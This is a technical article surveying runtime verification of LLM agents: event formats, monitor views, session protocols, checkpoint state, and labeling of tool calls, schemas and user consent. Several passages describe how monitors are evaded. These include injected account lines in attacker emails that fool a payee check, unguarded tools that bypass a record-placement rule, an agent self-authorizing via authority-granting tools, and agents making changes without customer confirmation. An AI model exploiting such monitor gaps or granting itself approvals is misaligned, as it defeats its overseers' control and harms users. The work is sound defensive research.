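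The developer of llmcontract raised this problem in May 2026 in the forum thread *Built llmsessioncontract on AgentMiddleware*. The developer had decided against reporting PresentOptions automatically after each text response from the model, because a text response doesn't always present options. A reviewer agreed that detection from free text would be brittle, and recommended automatic detection only when the model has to respond in a fixed format. For approvals, the reviewer suggested using the framework's own mechanism for pausing a run until a person responds, so that the host program could not omit the step. Version 0.4.0 of the library added both.

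Another participant argued that the record of an approval should include what the user was shown and who approved it, so that someone can later reconstruct what the user agreed to.

### A common event format

An application may need several of these observation points at once, and each produces data in its own format. AgenticRV converts everything into what Ferrando calls canonical events. A canonical event is a tuple

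e = ⟨ι, a, k, t, d⟩

where ι is the event's identifier, a is the adapter that produced it, k is its kind, t is its time and d is its data. An adapter is the code that connects AgenticRV to one source, such as LangGraph, the library that runs LangChain's agents. A call to the booking tool might produce this event:

⟨17, LangGraph, tool call, 14:02:09, {tool: book_flight, phase: before, trip: Rome}⟩

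The format standardizes only the outer structure, and the contents of d depend on the source. The trace lists events in the order the monitors receive them, which can differ from the order of their timestamps.

AgenticRV uses two functions to give each monitor its own view of these events. The first selects the fields the monitor may receive, and the second converts them into the monitor's input, such as an event label or a set of true-or-false values. Either function can discard an event. Ferrando proves that a monitor can give exact answers only if its view keeps the information its rule depends on. The views limit what AgenticRV passes to each monitor, but they don't protect the remaining data from a malicious monitor running in the same Python process.

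Ferrando's main example is an agent that responds to incidents in a computer system. It collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint, repairs the system and sends a report to an outside address. One monitor checks a temporal rule that any repair must have an approval within the last six steps and a checkpoint within the last three. This monitor receives the name of the tool and several true-or-false values, including one for whether the report contains a secret, but not the report itself. A second monitor receives the report's text and destination, but no history of approvals.

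Ferrando ran both on scripted workflows containing 34 tool requests, six of which were unsafe.

| Active monitors | Unsafe requests that ran (of 6) | Safe requests blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 0 |
| temporal monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| report monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a report sent to an unapproved address and a secret report that the application had wrongly marked as harmless. The report monitor missed a repair without approval and one whose approval was too old. Ferrando built these cases to test the two views, so the results don't indicate how often real agents make such requests.

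The choice of events also affects any time limit that a monitor counts in steps. If AgenticRV hides the diagnostic events from the temporal monitor, fewer steps separate an approval from the repair, and an old approval can pass as recent. Splitting one event into several adds steps, so a recent approval can look old. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors for simulated military planning agents, such as one that organizes medical evacuations. A single tool call by these agents can make several facts true at once. Counting each fact as a separate step would distort every time limit without raising an error, so Kekatos and colleagues give all the facts from one call the same timestamp.

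Their event format also records the actor that caused each event. They added a check on the actor after finding that the agent's tools included those that grant authority, so the agent could authorize itself to release a patient's record and satisfy the rule requiring authorization. Now only an authorization from someone else counts. In a session type, the direction in `?UserApproval` serves the same purpose.

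### Holding an operation or only reporting it

Some observation points can hold an operation while the monitor checks it, and Ferrando calls their events decision events. Others only report what is happening or has already happened, and Ferrando calls their events observation events. If the call to the booking tool is a decision event, the airline receives nothing until the monitor responds. If it is an observation event, the monitor can reach the same verdict, but the booking may already have gone through.

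An event's timing doesn't show whether the monitor can stop it. If the developer has configured the adapter only to observe, AgenticRV can report an MCP request before the client sends it but can't stop it. Its adapters have the following boundaries.

| Source | Operations AgenticRV can hold | Events it can only report |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | starting a run through the proxy, explicit changes to the saved state, calls to guarded tools | steps of the run and the routes between them, model calls, data retrieval, reads of the state, checkpoints, pauses, retries, completions, errors |
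| MCP | starting a session, tool calls, requests to read data | capabilities agreed at the start, results, errors, cancellations |
| A2A | discovery, outgoing messages, requests to start, follow or cancel a task | status updates, partial and finished outputs, responses, failures |
| AgenticRV itself | none | the action it took after a verdict, and the outcome |

At a boundary that holds operations, AgenticRV can allow, log, block or replace each one. For MCP and A2A, the developer chooses whether the adapter holds requests or only reports them.

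AgenticRV can guard a LangGraph tool but can only report a model call. This is usually enough to protect the outside world, because only tool calls can affect it. AgenticRV can also miss model calls, because LangGraph reports them only when they go through LangChain's components. In Ferrando's demonstration with a live model, the program contacted the model over a direct HTTP connection, so AgenticRV recorded no model events.

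Holding operations adds little delay compared with a model's response, which usually takes seconds. On a laptop, a single-step LangGraph run took 0.22 milliseconds without AgenticRV and 1.33 milliseconds with AgenticRV and one monitor that responded immediately. A guarded tool took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitors and 1.17 with eight. These figures exclude the time a real monitor needs to reach a verdict.

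### Monitor state lost in a pause

A monitor's verdicts depend on its current state, so that state has to last as long as the session. This is harder when agents wait for people. When a LangGraph run pauses for approval, LangGraph saves a checkpoint of the run's state under a thread ID. The user may respond a day later, and a different process may then load the checkpoint and continue the run.

The reviewer in *Built llmsessioncontract on AgentMiddleware* noticed that llmcontract kept its monitor's state in an ordinary Python object, outside the checkpoint. If the server restarts while a user is considering three flights, a new process resumes the run when the user approves one, and it creates a new monitor in its initial state. That state accepts only a search, so the monitor reports the approval as a violation.

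The reviewer called this a significant risk because agents with an approval step almost always rely on checkpoints. The developer agreed and acknowledged that the published booking demonstration was the kind of program that would break first. Version 0.4.0 stores the monitor's current state and trace in the checkpoint.

Version 0.4.1 offers a similar remedy for programs that don't use LangChain. According to PyPI, a monitor can export its trace for the host program to store anywhere, and the library later rebuilds the monitor by replaying the trace from the start. This restores the right state only if the protocol hasn't changed. If a developer deploys a stricter protocol while sessions are paused, a trace that followed the old protocol may violate the new one.

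A resumed run can also report the same event twice. LangGraph divides a run into functions called nodes. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains that a resumed node restarts from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. Suppose one node displays the flights, reports PresentOptions and then pauses for approval. When the user responds, the node reports PresentOptions again. A monitor in a separate service is now waiting for UserApproval, so it reports a violation.

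A monitor can avoid this by keeping its state in the checkpoint. The pause stops the node before it returns its state changes, so the second attempt starts from the same monitor state as the first.

*Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a question Anthony posted on the LangChain forum, describes the same effect in ordinary logs, where lines appear again after every resume. According to the reply, a LangGraph node has no supported way to detect that it is resuming. An internal flag exists, but it is also set when a node runs again after an error. The reply recommends moving the code before the interrupt into a separate node, saving a marker that the work is done, or giving each record an identifier so that a later step can remove duplicates. A separate node would suit the booking protocol, with one node presenting the flights and the next waiting for approval.

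### One monitor shared by several runs

The forum reviewer also found that two runs could share one monitor if a program reused the same middleware object. Suppose Alice's agent has searched and presented its options, and Alice has approved a flight. The monitor is now waiting for `!BookFlight`. If Bob's agent then tries to book a flight without searching, the monitor accepts the booking because of Alice's approval. When Alice's agent makes its own booking, the monitor reports a violation.

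Storing the monitor's state under each run's thread ID also fixes this, because Alice and Bob have different threads. The fault also occurs outside llmcontract. The release notes of Strands Agents, another agent framework, list a fix that prevents parallel invocations from corrupting an agent's state.

Ferrando deliberately tested the same kind of confusion. The incident agent approves reports through a local LangGraph tool and sends them through MCP. Each report needs an approval for its own incident. Six of the eight requests to send a report in the test workflows are unsafe.

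| What the temporal monitor receives | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph and MCP events, separated by incident | 0 | 0 |
| the same events without the incident's identifier | 1 | 0 |
| MCP events only, separated by incident | 0 | 2 |

AgenticRV does not separate concurrent tasks automatically, so the developer has to keep an identifier in the events and a separate monitor state for each task. Without the identifier, an approval for one incident allowed a report about another. Even within one task, an agent may run two tools at the same time. Both calls could then pass the check before either one's effect is recorded, unless the program checks and releases each call as one indivisible step.

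### Calls and events that never reach the monitor

In the last row of that table, the approvals came from a local tool, so a monitor that received only MCP events had no record of them and blocked both legitimate reports. If the missing event is the dangerous action itself, the monitor reports nothing and the action goes ahead.

Kekatos and colleagues found this second fault in their own system. One of their rules restricts where an agent may place a patient's record, but the monitor enforced it only on the tools they had connected to the check. They had not connected three other tools that could also place a record, one for creating records, one for copying them and one for producing summaries from them. An agent could therefore get around the rule by copying a record straight to a forbidden location. They found the three gaps in different ways, including through a run in which a live agent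 happened to perform the actions in an order that avoided the check.

They concluded that complete enforcement depends on which tools pass through the check, however well the rules are written. They then added a test that tries to put a record in a forbidden location with every tool that can place one, and requires the monitor to refuse each attempt. A developer of a travel assistant could similarly test every tool that can spend the customer's money, including general-purpose tools such as a web browser.

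An event can also get lost between an observation point and the monitor, for example when a queue overflows. The monitor is then desynchronized, meaning its state no longer matches the interaction's actual state. If the lost event is the user's approval, the monitor is still waiting for it when the agent makes the approved booking.

AgenticRV numbers the events as they arrive and keeps a separate ordered queue for each monitor. When it detects a gap, it marks the affected monitor as desynchronized instead of relying on its old state. This works only for events that an adapter has reported, because a call through an unwrapped client never receives a number and so leaves no gap.

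## Labels from tool calls and other structured outputs

Tool calls are the easiest events to label. For the booking protocol, the labeler can look up the tool's name, so `search_flights` becomes SearchFlights and `book_flight` becomes BookFlight. The forum post *Built llmsessioncontract on AgentMiddleware* explains that each transition in llmcontract's LangChain module refers to the tool's Python function, so the developer doesn't have to type these names. A misspelled function name therefore causes an error when the program starts, instead of a label that never matches.

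### One tool, many actions

Looking up the tool's name works only if each tool does one kind of thing. Coding agents rely heavily on a few general tools. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of their workloads, three tools account for over 80% of Claude's calls and 95% of those from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The most general is the shell, which runs any command the model writes. In an extreme case from *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the shell is the agent's only tool for working on the code, so reading a file and overwriting it have the same tool name. A tool that sends web requests causes the same problem for a travel assistant, because it can both look up a fare and buy the ticket.

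The labeler can examine the command instead. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) describes a parser that assigns four attributes to each call by matching patterns in it. One is the operation, which has ten categories, including searching, reading a file, changing a file, running tests, and "unknown" for calls that no pattern covers. The other three are the role of the target file (test or non-test), the type of change, and how the agent read the file.

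The same action can also appear under several names. *SWE-chat* (2026), which covers nearly two million tool calls from real coding sessions, puts text searches in a single category, whether the agent used a dedicated search tool or ran `grep` in the shell. The shell also has different names in different agents.

Some shell commands can do as much as the shell itself. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) breaks down the shell commands that agents ran on DABStep, a data analysis benchmark. With one version of Google's Gemma model, 54.7% were `grep`, which only searches text. With Qwen models, 37 to 39% were `python3`, which can run any program. To label a `python3` command, a parser would have to work out what the program does. A developer who needs to monitor purchases is better off giving the agent a separate booking tool and keeping the payment credentials where the shell can't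 reach them.

### Arguments, results and counters

Even a tool with one purpose can need more than one label. For example, whether a refund is acceptable may depend on the amount, the account and the number of earlier refunds. ContrAgent (Xiao et al.) therefore describes each action with a set of true-or-false tests called interaction predicates.

An interaction predicate is a function P(s, a, c), where s is the state of the session, a is the record of the current action, and c is a parameter such as a limit or a text pattern. The state contains the events so far, facts carried over from them (such as the caller's identity), and counters. The function is deterministic and does not use a language model.

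Suppose the limit is again $42, and an agent that has already made one refund proposes another, of $50, to the caller's own account. Some of ContrAgent's predicates would have these values:

| Predicate | What it tests | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Call(refund) | the agent is calling the refund tool | true |
| ArgHas(refund, reason, "damaged") | the stated reason matches a pattern | true |
| Match(account, caller_account) | the account is the one stored for this caller | true |
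| Perm(refunds) | the caller has the required permission | true |
| Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42 | the amount is within the limit | false |
| Cnt(refund) ≤ 2 | the session has at most two refund calls, including this one | true |
| OutHas(refund, "completed") | the tool's result matches a pattern | not available yet |

The automaton reads the set of predicate values as one symbol. n predicates can produce up to 2ⁿ symbols, but nobody has to list them because the rules refer to predicates by name.

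All the predicates in the table except OutHas have values before the refund tool runs, so ContrAgent can stop the call. ContrAgent includes the proposed call in the counters while checking the rules and removes it if the call is rejected. Otherwise a rejected refund would use up part of the customer's allowance.

When a tool returns, ContrAgent adds the result to the existing record rather than counting it as a new step, so "next" in a rule means the agent's next action. In llmcontract's booking protocol, the airline's confirmation is a separate event. In both systems, a rule about completed refunds has to use the result, since a call can fail.

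Other numeric predicates measure the tokens used so far, the length of an argument, the number of consecutive calls to one tool, and the time since an earlier event. ContrAgent separates predicates that the agent controls, such as which tool it calls, from those its environment controls, such as results and permissions. A contract's assumption may use only the environment's predicates, so an agent can't escape a rule by choosing calls that make the assumption false.

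Predicates like Call and Num leave little room for labeling errors because they read values directly from the record. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures. Replacing the most influential predicate, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, with its true value raised the share of unsafe runs that ContrAgent detected only from 75.1% to 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to violations that no contract covered, which better labels would not have caught. Predicates that search free text for a pattern are less reliable, and counters are accurate only if the framework reports events correctly.

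### Responses that follow a schema

A developer can also give PresentOptions a structured form, although it is not a tool call. The developer defines a type, such as a list of flights, each with a number, a departure time and a price, and the framework requires the model's response to fit it. llmcontract then compares the response's type with the type attached to the next transition. If they match, it records PresentOptions without reading the text.

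The user's decisions can be labelled the same way. When a run pauses for one, the web page can return a label such as "approve", "modify" or "deny". The reviewer in the forum thread pointed out that llmcontract accepted any string as this label, so a typo in the page's code would match no transition and leave the session stuck without an error message. They recommended defining the permitted values in advance and raising an error immediately for anything else.

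A schema guarantees that a response has the required fields and that each contains the right kind of value, but not that the values are true. A response can fit the flight schema and still list a flight that doesn't exist.

Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured this gap with 300 restaurant orders. Four open models converted each order into a structured object with a status (accepted, needs clarification, or rejected for safety) and a list of items. With the schema enforced, the results were:

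| Model | Fits the schema | Correct status | Whole order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 98.7% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 69.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 78.0% | 30.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 61.0% | 2.0% |

All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the scoring was strict, since leaving out a default size made the whole order wrong. Even so, the last two columns show that the best model almost always chose the right status but got the contents wrong in nearly one order in five. The status would be the natural event label in a protocol for taking orders, but a monitor that used only the status would accept those incorrect orders. For example, one customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and Qwen3 produced a valid order for two bowls with avocado.

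*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar gap when models extract information from documents, images and recordings. Nearly all models could produce output in the required format, but the best model got 83.0% of values right from text, 67.2% from images and 23.7% from audio.

For the same reason, schema errors are a poor warning sign. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tests a simple monitor that withholds an agent's answer after the second malformed call or tool error. On 442 recorded runs with GPT-4o-mini, most malformed calls disappeared once the model was given the tools' parameter schemas, and the error check then fired on only 2.7% of runs. The full monitor, which also withheld answers containing numbers that no tool had returned, did worse than withholding the same share of answers at random.

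Li recommends checking every order against the menu and the safety rules, and refusing any that fail. A travel assistant could likewise compare each flight in a typed response with the search results before the monitor accepts the response as PresentOptions.

### Tools the developer did not write

Looking up labels by tool name requires someone to label each tool in advance. That is easy for two tools but not for an assistant that connects to dozens of MCP servers, whose operators can add tools at any time.

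The servers could supply the labels. MCP lets a server mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or in contact with outside systems. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected these hints for 98,291 tools and found that 26.0% had none. One publisher had supplied 45% of all the tools, each with a full set of hints, and without that publisher 47.2% had none. The hint about destructive actions applies only to tools that can change something, and only 12.9% of tools had a usable value for it.

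*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no hints, although none had a serious schema error. Each server in the sample had hints on either all of its tools or none. The hints may also be wrong. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Neither Side Confirms* that, under the MCP specification, clients are to distrust the hints unless they trust the server.

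Another option is to guess from the tool's name. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a labeler that searches each name for keywords. It has five classes of risky action:

- destroying data (`delete`, `cancel`)
- removing a protection (`disable`, `unlock`)
- spending money (`transfer`, `book_`)
- sending data out (`share`, `upload`)
- operating a device or changing settings (`set_`, `execute`)

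The labeler uses another list, with words such as `confirm` and `approve`, to identify approvals. In one recorded run, the agent called `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The labeler discarded the first two calls and labeled `confirm_for_deletion` as an approval and `delete` as a destructive action, so the monitor reported nothing. But the name `confirm_for_deletion` doesn't show whether a person confirmed anything.

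To measure accuracy, the researchers labeled 54 tool names by hand without looking at the monitor's results. The keyword labeler had a precision of 0.90 (90% of the risky classes it assigned were correct) and a recall of 0.84 (it assigned 84% of the classes in the hand labels). The main label was exactly right for 47 of the 54 names. The labeler found all seven tools that destroy data but missed two of the six that send data out.

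These figures probably flatter the method. There were only 32 risky classes to find, and precision had been 0.84 before the researchers corrected an error that affected some of the same names. The labeler matched any part of a name, which caused several mistakes:

- The keyword `ack`, meant for acknowledgements, also matched `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack`, because "slack" ends in those letters. The labeler counted 595 such calls as approvals.
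- `authorize` matched `list_authorized_personnel`, which only looks up names.
- `transaction` matched `get_most_recent_transactions`, so reading an account's history counted as spending money.

Wrongly reporting an approval is worse than wrongly reporting a risky action. If the labeler reports a payment that didn't happen, someone has to investigate a false alarm, but a false approval made the monitor accept every later risky action in the run. After the correction, the monitor detected 63.9% of successful attacks in the Slack tasks, up from 40.3%.

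The researchers replaced `ack` with `acknowledge` and excluded names with prefixes such as `get_` and `list_`, but the underlying problem remains. The corrected list of approvals still contains `otp`, for one-time passwords, so a travel assistant's `calculate_carbon_footprint` tool would count as an approval because "footprint" contains those letters. Matching whole words would prevent this mistake but would not resolve the doubt about `confirm_for_deletion`.

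The monitor was also rerun with four versions of the labels. The first two results columns cover AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions, and the last covers STAC, a collection of attacks that each combine several harmless-looking tool calls.

| Labels | AgentDojo attacks flagged | AgentDojo harmless runs flagged | STAC attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| keywords, after the corrections | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
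| hand labels where available, keywords elsewhere | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| keywords plus any classes they had missed | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| no label for tools that matched several classes | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

More accurate labels increased detection but made the monitor flag many more harmless runs. Since AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, every additional action labeled risky triggered an alarm, whether or not it was legitimate.

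Keywords may also do much worse on tools outside a benchmark. Yao and colleagues searched the source code of MCP servers for destructive tools, using keywords in names together with descriptions, hints and signs of a confirmation step. When they checked the search against a full list of the tools in 40 code repositories, it had flagged only 54 of 319 destructive tools. It missed 131 because it did not detect their definitions in the code, and it flagged fewer than a third of the 188 it did detect. Their definition of "destructive" is broad and includes sending messages and running arbitrary commands.

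Having language models read the code gave better results. Two models from different companies agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases, and a third settled the disagreements. Two human annotators then checked a sample. The models' labels matched theirs for 51 of the 56 tools the annotators were sure about. In the other five cases, the models had labeled a reversible or harmless action, such as renaming a project, as destructive. A developer could label each tool this way once, when installing it, and look up the label during runs. They would need to recheck the labels whenever the server's code changed.

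### Where a value came from

Some labels depend on information from earlier in the run, which an attacker may have supplied. For example, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* has a rule against transfers to unknown payees. The rule's labeler treats a payee as known if an earlier message contains a line formatted like an account record, with the word "recipient" or "sender" followed by an account number. An email from an attacker could also contain such a line.

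To test this, the researchers added one line with the attacker's account number to each of the 403 attacked banking runs that the rule had flagged. They did the same with 203 runs of an office assistant, where a similar rule flags emails to people outside the user's directory. The table shows how often the added line made the monitor accept the attacker as known.

| Form of the added line | Banking | Office |
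|---|---|---|
| a directory or account entry | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| the same entry in a quoted or forwarded message | 94.0% | 99.0% |
| a mention in ordinary text | 0% | 0% |
| an entry with the account number or address reformatted | 0% | 0% |

These were recorded runs, so only the monitor read the added line and no language model was involved. Anyone who can write text in the expected form can mislead a monitor that relies only on form.

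An obvious remedy is to accept account records only from tool results. That fails here because AgentDojo's attackers hide their text in tool results, and the office rule already ignored everything else. What worked was to accept a value only if it answers a lookup that the agent itself issued:

`known(p) if and only if once (lookup(t) and next result(t, p))`

In this formula, p is the payee and t identifies a specific lookup, such as a request for the account's past transactions. The payee is known if the agent issued lookup t earlier and the next event was the result of t, containing p. The labeler ignores a line in an email because it is not the result of such a lookup.

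With this definition, none of the added lines changed a verdict, and the monitor flagged as many attacks and as many harmless runs as before. The two definitions gave identical results on the original runs, so a test without an attacker would not have shown that one of them was unsafe.

The researchers note that the remedy would not stop an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or control the tool that answers it. The banking rule treats anyone who has previously sent the user money as a known payee, so an attacker might also qualify by first sending the user a small payment.

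The formula also assumes that each result comes directly after its lookup. Agents often issue several calls at once, so the labeler has to match calls and results by their identifiers, which may not be unique. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of agent runs on scientific research ideas, the agents typically issue three calls at a time, and an identifier is unique only within one batch. Identifiers recur in 723 runs, and one appears 36 times. The labeler should therefore match calls and results separately within each batch, because a single table for the whole run could attach a result to the wrong lookup.

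In its AgentDojo tests, ContrAgent treats a value as untrusted if a tool result introduced it and the user never mentioned it. It blocks an action with outside effects if the target is untrusted and not on the task's list of legitimate targets. This works when the model copies an address or adds text around it, but ContrAgent can't trace information that the model rewrites.

### A record with enough information

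The researchers behind the lookup remedy proposed three further conditions. A trusted contact must have existed before the session began, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee must require explicit confirmation. They could not test these conditions, because the recorded runs did not contain the necessary information. They therefore propose that every event record have twelve fields. For an approved flight booking, the record might look like this:

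| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | 14:02:09, with the date |
| `actor` | the travel assistant |
| `tool` | `book_flight` |
| `action` | purchase |
| `object` | the morning flight to Rome |
| `recipient` | the airline |
| `source` | the search result that listed the flight |
| `approval_id` | the identifier of the user's approval |
| `session_id` | the identifier of this conversation |
| `state_before` | no ticket |
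| `state_after` | ticket issued |
| `trust_domain` | the airline's own server |

The attack benchmarks the researchers examined record the tool and the action, and sometimes the object or recipient. They lack timestamps, approval and session identifiers, the state before and after an action, and the trust domain. The researchers argue that recording all twelve values would add little overhead, because the program running the agent has them when it calls a tool. However, `state_after` can't be recorded until the tool returns.

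Adding a field such as `approval_id` does not ensure that the system can fill it. If the user approves a flight by clicking a button, the host program can give the click an identifier and copy it into the field. But if the user types "fine, the early one then", a labeler first has to recognize the message as an approval and work out which flight it refers to.

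## Labels from free text

A labeler has to interpret "fine, the early one then" to label it as UserApproval, and the interpretation can be wrong. The agent's own messages raise the same problem whenever the model writes prose instead of filling in a schema.

### The labeler as a function of the history

Alamdari and colleagues give a definition of a labeler that covers these cases. They treat the agent as a black box that receives an input and produces an output at each step. Let I be the set of possible inputs, O the set of possible outputs, and P the set of propositions that appear in the rules. The labeler is a function

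L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P

(I × O)⁺ is the set of all non-empty sequences of input-output pairs, and 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. The labeler therefore takes all input-output pairs so far and returns the set of propositions that hold now. This set may be empty or contain several propositions. For example, if the user says yes and the agent books a flight in the same step, both UserApproval and BookFlight hold.

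In the simplest case, L needs only the latest pair. A call to `book_flight` makes BookFlight true whatever came before it. Approval is harder to label because each pair consists of an input and the output that follows it, so a user's "yes" is in one pair and the question it answers is in the previous one. "Yes" is an approval if the agent has just offered to book the 9:40 flight, but not if it has just asked whether the user wants a window seat. "Fine, the early one then" may depend on a list of flights from several messages back, if the user asked about luggage in between.

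Traditional runtime monitoring assumes that the monitor can observe every proposition directly. Alamdari and colleagues point out that a language model's output may reveal only part of what a proposition depends on, so the labeler often needs the history as well.

A developer can move some of this history into the protocol. For example, the protocol could have separate labels for an offer to book and a question about seats, and a single label, Affirm, for any kind of "yes". The labeler then only has to recognize an affirmative reply, and the monitor's state determines what the user affirmed. But the offer and the question are also free text, so a labeler still has to tell them apart.

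The definition does not specify how L works. Alamdari and colleagues list classifiers, unit tests, human feedback and language models as possible labelers. The main options for detecting a user's consent are a keyword search, an intent classifier and a language model.

### Searching for words

Concordat's consent test searches the customer's latest message for the words "yes", "yep" and "yeah". Sikaroudi counts a message containing any of them as a confirmation, and any other message cancels an earlier confirmation. The test takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same message.

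| The agent's last message | The user's reply | Does the user approve a booking? | Does the reply pass the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| offers to book the 9:40 flight | "yes" | yes | yes |
| offers to book the 9:40 flight | "go ahead" | yes, in ordinary speech | no |
| offers to book the 9:40 flight | "yes, but not that one" | no | yes |
| asks about a window seat | "yes" | no | yes |
| lists three flights | "fine, the early one then" | yes | no |

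Sikaroudi gives "yes, but not that one" as an example of what the test would wrongly accept. The window seat case results from reading only the latest message.

Of the 49 flagged changes that Sikaroudi checked by hand, two were doubtful because the user had said "go ahead". Both came from the same task, and Sikaroudi left them as violations because the airline's policy requires an explicit "yes". If "go ahead" counted as confirmation, the gpt-4.1 agent would have broken the rule in 12 tasks instead of 13.

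An earlier version of the test, used with cooperative customers, also accepted "go ahead" and "proceed". Sikaroudi rescored that run with the stricter test and found one change by the Concordat agent that followed a message without a "yes", so the choice of words made little difference to the counts. But the simulated customers in the pressure runs followed instructions about when to say yes, and real customers probably agree in more varied ways.

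As with tool names, a false approval is the worse error. If "go ahead" is missed, the agent only has to ask again, but if "yes, but not that one" is labeled as approval, the customer may pay for the wrong flight. A longer list of affirmative words would reduce the misses but not the false approvals. Rejecting any message that contains "not" would catch the second message but also reject "yes, why not".

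False approvals are also hard to find in Concordat's results, because the same test unlocks the tools and counts the violations. Sikaroudi acknowledges that this definition guarantees the Concordat agent's record of no unconfirmed changes. The manual check covered only the changes the test had flagged, so it could not reveal a change the test had wrongly accepted as confirmed.

### How often there is an approval to find

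A labeler can find an approval only if the user had a chance to give one. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* searches the users' messages in three collections of recorded runs for approvals.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of user messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with permission before the change or harmful step | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

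AgentDojo's single user message comes before the agent has proposed anything, so there is no approval for a labeler to find.

STAC's users can send up to five messages, so approvals are possible there. The researchers narrowed their search in stages:

- Tool names suggested an approval in 6 of the 483 attack chains.
- A loose keyword search of the users' messages found approval language in 70.
- A stricter search for phrases that grant permission found 39.
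- In only 3 did the permission come before the harmful step.

The users' messages thus revealed far more approvals than the tool names did, but nearly all came too late to authorize anything. STAC explains that its attacks work by inserting the harmful step without going back to the user.

τ-bench's much higher figure reflects its confirmation rule. All 1,039 approvals in its runs answer a message in which the agent made no tool call, which suggests that the agent had stopped to propose something. The rate varied with the task and the model. In the airline runs it was 58.0% with GPT-4o and 46.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in the shop runs it was 65.4% and 47.4%.

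These are keyword counts, so they contain labeling errors of their own. The agent changed the database in 88.7% of the τ-bench runs, and in roughly four out of ten of those runs the search found no permission before the change. The agent may have broken the policy in some of these, while in others the customer may have agreed in words the search did not cover. Someone would have to read the conversations to tell which happened.

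τ-bench's runs are therefore a better test for a consent labeler than the attack collections, although they contain no attacks. The researchers suggest that the most valuable new benchmark would combine τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's labelled attacks.

### Intent classifiers

An intent classifier sorts messages by what the user wants, whatever words they use. It takes a sentence from the user and returns one intent from a fixed list, together with any parameters in the sentence, such as a date or a position. Chatbot frameworks such as Rasa and Dialogflow relied on these classifiers before language models became common.

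Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando (2024), in *RV4Chatbot*, connected this kind of chatbot to a runtime monitor. One of their examples is a chatbot that helps a user lay out a simulated factory floor by adding, moving and removing robots. A request passes through the system in these steps:

1. The user types a request, such as adding a robot at a certain position.
2. The classifier returns the intent (add a robot) and its parameters (which robot, and where).
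3. The chatbot sends both to the monitor, which checks them against the protocol. A rule might forbid adding a robot where there already is one.
4. If the monitor reports no violation, the chatbot chooses its next action and sends that to the monitor as well.
5. If the action passes too, the chatbot carries it out. After a violation at either check, it explains the problem to the user and waits for a new message.

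Only the user's messages needed a classifier, because the developer had written the chatbot's possible responses in advance and each action already had a name. A language model agent composes its own responses, so its monitor has to label those too.

The main drawback is that the developer must first list the intents and write example sentences for each one, although Gatti and colleagues note that such classifiers perform well with few examples. The classifier can then label each message without calling a large language model.

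The classifier's errors pass to the monitor. If the classifier labels a request to remove a robot as a request to add one, the monitor checks the wrong request. Gatti and colleagues deliberately leave this problem aside because they study whether a conversation is consistent, not whether the classifier labels each message correctly. They mention earlier tests of hotel booking chatbots that found errors in intent recognition.

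For consent, a developer could define an "affirm" intent with examples such as "yes", "sure" and "go ahead". The classifier could then recognize similar phrases that no one had listed. "Yes, but not that one" is still hard to label if the only choices are "affirm" and "deny", because it partly affirms and partly denies. Rasa's classifier also labels one message at a time, and the framework adds the result to its record of the conversation afterwards. A "yes" about a window seat therefore gets the same intent as a "yes" about a booking, so the monitor has to supply the context.

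### Asking a language model about each proposition

A language model can read the question and answer together, and it needs no training for a new label. The developer describes a proposition in ordinary language and asks the model whether it is true of the conversation.

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, built a checker on this principle. A domain expert writes predicates, each with a description, and rules that connect them. Their example is the ban on chewing gum on Singapore's railways. One predicate, InRailway(x), means that person x is on railway premises, and another, ChewGum(x), means that x chews gum or tries to. The rule is:

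`InRailway(x) implies not ChewGum(x)`

The checker first uses a language model to find the people in a text and assign each predicate a value of True, False or Unknown. In one story, Alex chews gum on a train, and the gum flies out and lands on a stranger's shirt.

| Person | InRailway | ChewGum |
|---|---|---|
| Alex | True | True |
| the stranger | True | Unknown |

The stranger's value is Unknown because the story does not mention whether the stranger is chewing gum. Ordinary logical inference from the rule and these values then shows that Alex has broken the rule. If the inference produces a new fact, the checker queries the model being tested about that fact and compares the model's answer with the inferred result.

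When Zhang and colleagues used the checker alongside various language models to detect violations of the railway law, the share of violations found rose by between 15.7% and 50.2%, depending on the model. In a test on inequalities, the checker detected 52.2% of the incorrect solutions. These figures don't include false alarms, which a labeler can raise if it answers True too often.

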